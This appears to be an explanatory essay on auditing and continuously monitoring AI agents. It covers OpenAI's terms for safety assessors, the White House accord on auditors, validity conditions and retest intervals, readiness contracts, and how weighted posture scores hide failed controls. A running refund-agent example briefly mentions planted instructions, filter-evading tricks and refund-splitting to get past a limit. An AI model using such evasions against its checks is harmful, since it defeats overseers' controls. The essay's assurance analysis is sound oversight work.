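OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a weakness that attackers could use. For example, a tester who discovers how to split refunds shouldn't post the method while it still works. But the agreement needs a publication deadline, or a company could suppress a finding by never finishing the repair.

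### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The internal team's work resembles an internal audit. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements.

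The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

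The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check, so the first contracts may leave the audit's scope vague or let the company define it later.

Professional auditors have complained that the accord has no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could commission a thorough assessment and another a superficial one, and both would meet the commitment. A firm might even assess a control it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews.

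Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would probably gain from such rules. A second auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible market would protect the public and also keep careful auditors from being undercut.

The accord clearly leaves these questions open, so the complaint is fair despite their interest, but that interest is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose. A ban on assessing controls that a firm helped to design would cost large audit firms some business, so it's hard to dismiss as self-serving. A strict accreditation requirement could exclude small nonprofits that know how to test models but have never audited a company. Desai accepts that the work needs expertise in both testing and auditing.

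Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also have an interest in the rules, because some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Nearly everyone with experience of this work either sells it or does it, so a government writing the rules will have to rely partly on people the rules affect.

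### When a result stops applying

Even an independent auditor's test result applies only while certain conditions, called validity conditions, stay true. For the refund test, these might be that release 4.2 runs with the tested settings, the limit is $100, and the agent has no other way to pay customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state such conditions explicitly and that a finding lapse automatically when an important one fails.

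A change at the shop usually affects some results and leaves others intact.

| What changes | Example | What to test again | What probably still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the agent's language model | Refusals, refund decisions and resistance to planted instructions | The refund limit, if the service and the routes to it are unchanged |
| Tool | The agent can now issue vouchers | Every route by which the agent can give away money | The input filter's error rates |
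| Permission | The limit rises from $100 to $400 | Amounts around the new limit, and the estimated loss from each miss | Whether the log captures every payment |
| Users | Customers start sending their own shopping agents | The filter's miss rate and false-block rate | The refund limit |
| Attackers | A trick for beating the filter spreads online | The filter's miss rate | The refund limit |

Some of these changes can easily trigger a retest. For example, the shop can refuse to launch a new release until the affected tests have passed again. But the shop may not notice that its customers have started using agents, and a trick can spread online without any change to the shop's software. The shop therefore needs regular checks as well as retests triggered by events. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews for governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated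 monitoring for settings and behaviour that change quickly.

A simple calculation shows how much the interval matters. Suppose a lasting fault begins at a random time, a check runs every *T* days, and each check misses the fault with probability *m*, independently of the others. The average delay before a check finds the fault is:

*T* × (1/2 + *m*/(1 − *m*))

A quarterly check that never misses takes about 46 days on average to find a lasting fault, while a daily check that misses half the time takes only a day and a half. The daily check loses this advantage if it misses the same fault every time, for instance because it never tries a split refund. The shop therefore still needs an occasional deeper test to find faults that its routine checks can't detect.

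### Readiness contracts

Regular checks also need somebody to run them. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff without engineering training built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew. Such an agent can fail without anyone editing it, because a supplier updates the model, a document moves or a password expires.

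Their proposed remedy is a readiness contract, a list of observable conditions that an agent must meet before anyone relies on it. The organisation lists everything the agent depends on, turns the list into checks, and runs the checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. Each failure goes to a named person with a suggested repair. A contract for the refund agent might require that:

1. The order database responds and contains yesterday's orders.
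2. The refund service accepts a permitted test refund and refuses one above the limit.
3. The agent's credential works and has no extra permissions.
4. The agent makes acceptable decisions on a set of sample emails.
5. A named employee is responsible for the agent and receives its alerts.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, while the other four mostly have clear answers. Suppose a model update lowers the agent's accuracy from 98% to 90%, and the contract includes 20 independent sample emails. The weaker agent would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time, and the original agent would make at least one mistake about 33% of the time. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and the shop needs more samples or a record of results over several days.

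Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a language model with special instructions. They wrote six scenarios, such as a missing document or an agent with no owner, and decided the right finding for each before the test. The prototype's decisions matched those findings in all six. When it lacked evidence, it reported that readiness was unknown or that no outsider could verify the point.

Six successes show that the idea can work, but not how often. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the prototype could fail up to 39% of the time at 95% confidence. Levy and Berger acknowledge that they haven't measured missed faults or false alarms. The prototype also needs a separate scheduler to run continuously. Because it relies on a language model, a model update could degrade it as well as the agents it checks.

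False alarms could become a serious burden. If an agent has nine daily checks and each wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, its owner gets about 33 false alarms a year. A company with 200 such agents would get about 18 a day. Levy and Berger sensibly recommend stricter contracts for important agents and lighter checks for the rest.

### What a posture score averages away

Companies with many agents may want one number instead of thousands of check results. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) borrows the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where software continuously assesses whether a company's protections are working. Its framework links each legal or policy obligation to a claim, the claim to controls and the controls to evidence. The framework reduces each piece of evidence to success or failure, then combines the results for a system, an organisation or a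 group of organisations.

A weighted average is a simple way to combine them. If control *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, the score is:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose the shop gives its data-loss control, which stops customer records from leaving the company, a weight of 0.35. The refund limit also gets 0.35, the email filter 0.20 and log review 0.10. If only the data-loss control fails, the score is 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.65.

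| Controls that fail | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Data-loss control | 0.65 |
| Refund limit | 0.65 |
| Email filter and log review | 0.70 |

A manager who sees a score of 0.65 can't tell whether the agent is leaking customers' addresses or overpaying refunds, and different people need to respond to each problem. If the shop accepts any score above 0.60, it will keep running the agent during the leak. This happens because the weights let good results on refunds make up for a failure to protect addresses.

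Averaging across systems or over time makes the failure even harder to see. If the shop has ten agents and the other nine score 1.00, the shop's average is 0.965. If the data-loss control is off for one week in a 13-week quarter and everything else works, this agent's average for the quarter is 0.973.

The score also drops information before any averaging. A control that passed 10 tests and one that passed 300 both count as 1. A data-loss control that misses half of the outgoing records also counts as 1 if its check only confirms that somebody switched it on. An untested control has neither passed nor failed, so it fits neither value.

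Lupo and colleagues note that one failed control can invalidate the claim it supports. For example, the claim "customer records stay inside the company" is false during the leak, no matter how well the refund limit works. The shop could therefore treat some controls as essential and suspend the agent, or the affected part of its work, whenever one of them fails. It could still use the average to follow trends among less important controls. The dashboard should list each failed or untested control beside the number, with the date of the control's last successful test.

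The framework itself needs more testing. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks on a benchmark they devised, found them poorly suited to continuous monitoring, and rated their own "posture-ready". They also applied it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, using the Australian government's AI guardrails, which supports the claim that the framework can connect rules to evidence. A stronger test would be to switch off controls in a working system without warning and measure how soon the people watching the score notice.
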